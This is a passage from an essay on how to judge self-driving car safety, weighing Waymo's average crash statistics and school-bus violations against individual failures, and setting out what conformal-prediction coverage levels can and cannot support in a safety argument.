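A single crash can look better or worse depending on which driver the car is compared with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a Waymo car that hit a child at a school drop-off. The car braked faster than a typical driver would have, but a careful driver might have slowed down before any child ran into the road.

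People who defend judging safety by the average reply that delay also kills people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are almost perfect, which save 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 of the futures Kalra and Groves examined.

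The model assumes the cars improve with experience on the road. Kalra also accepted that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time was probably somewhere between the two scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a driverless vehicle company and said he had no influence on the work.

Recent results support the defenders' claim about average safety. Over 220 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault (Waymo, 2026). In September, Waymo (2026) reported that injury crashes were down by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. These are the company's own figures, but they are good evidence that the cars do not generally shift risk to people outside them. They are weaker evidence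 about deaths alone, because at the US rate that Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had only about four deaths in 270 million miles.

These figures also don't show how the cars behave around school buses. The regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known school-bus violations had happened after the company said it had fixed the fault (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

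The RAND argument is a strong case against keeping every driverless car off the road until the technology is nearly perfect, but a weak defense of a known fault that Waymo could correct while its cars keep driving. Waymo treated these as separate questions. In Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Waymo's safety chief cites the company's good record with pedestrians and announces the recall in the same statement.

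Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will judge each crash by asking whether a human driver would have avoided it. He imagines robotaxis that reduce annual deaths from 40,000 to 40, all of them horrific and of a kind no human driver would cause. He may be right about public opinion, but that doesn't show that the public should reject such cars. Accepting 39,960 more deaths a year to prevent those 40 would be very hard to justify. The robotaxi company would still have a duty to prevent the 40 if it could.

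### What a coverage level can support

In a safety argument, a coverage level can support a claim about how often prediction sets miss across a population. For example, a developer could claim that at most 0.1 percent of prediction sets will miss on trips like those in the calibration set. The claim should specify the places, weather, software version and period that the calibration covered, and give separate miss counts for recognisable situations.

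The developer can also use prediction sets to decide when a person should review an action, as KnowNo does. The safety argument then has to include the miss rate among the actions that nobody reviews and the reviewers' error rate. A worker who answers one short question about a school bus may need to see more than the question suggests, or a second worker may need to confirm any answer that allows the car to move.

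A third use is to set a budget of expected failures. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the operator should expect about ten misses in 10,000 uses and can plan for their consequences. If the misses are independent, 16 or more would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so a count that high is a reason to stop and investigate. A budget makes sense only if the operator can survive the budgeted failures and learn from them.

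For a single irreversible action, the developer has to add evidence about that action in that situation. Suppose the action is a self-driving car moving off after it has stopped for a school bus. About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in such encounters is below 0.1 percent. The developer would also need grounds for treating this encounter as similar to those 3,000, and would need to take the more pessimistic plausible theories seriously when modeling what could go wrong.

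The evidence required also depends on what else the car could do. If killing a child is counted as ten million times as bad as waiting, the car should drive on only when the probability of a death is below one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a death. A rule that the car must wait until the bus retracts its stop arm is far easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on estimating such a small probability.

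Sometimes no safe alternative exists, as when a surgeon must choose between two operations and waiting would be fatal. The surgeon should choose the operation with the lower estimated risk, even though it will happen only once, just as the man in Peirce's puzzle should draw from the mostly red pack. A safety argument can conclude that this was the better choice on the evidence, but not that the patient will survive.
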